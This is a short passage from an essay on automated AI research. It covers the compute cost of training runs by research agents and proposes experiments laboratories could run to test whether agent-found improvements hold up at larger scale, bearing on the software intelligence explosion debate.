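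Compute use rises quickly with longer tests. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) gives 45 hours on a B200, a recent Nvidia chip, as the time for a single run with 486 million parameters and 8 billion tokens, or about 0.8x. Seven hundred such runs would take 31,500 hours. The researchers think the remaining bottleneck for research agents is deciding what to try, more than writing or running the code, and they train models on the results of past experiments to improve that judgement. An agent that learns only from runs at 0.8x may learn to prefer whatever works best at that length.

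Laboratories could settle much of the dispute with data they already produce. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes studying how gains change with scale and giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets to show how much progress depends on compute. A laboratory could also record how many of its agents' improvements still work in models ten, a hundred and a thousand times larger, and at the training length of a released model. The results would support Davidson's side if that share stayed high and the sceptics if it fell steeply.
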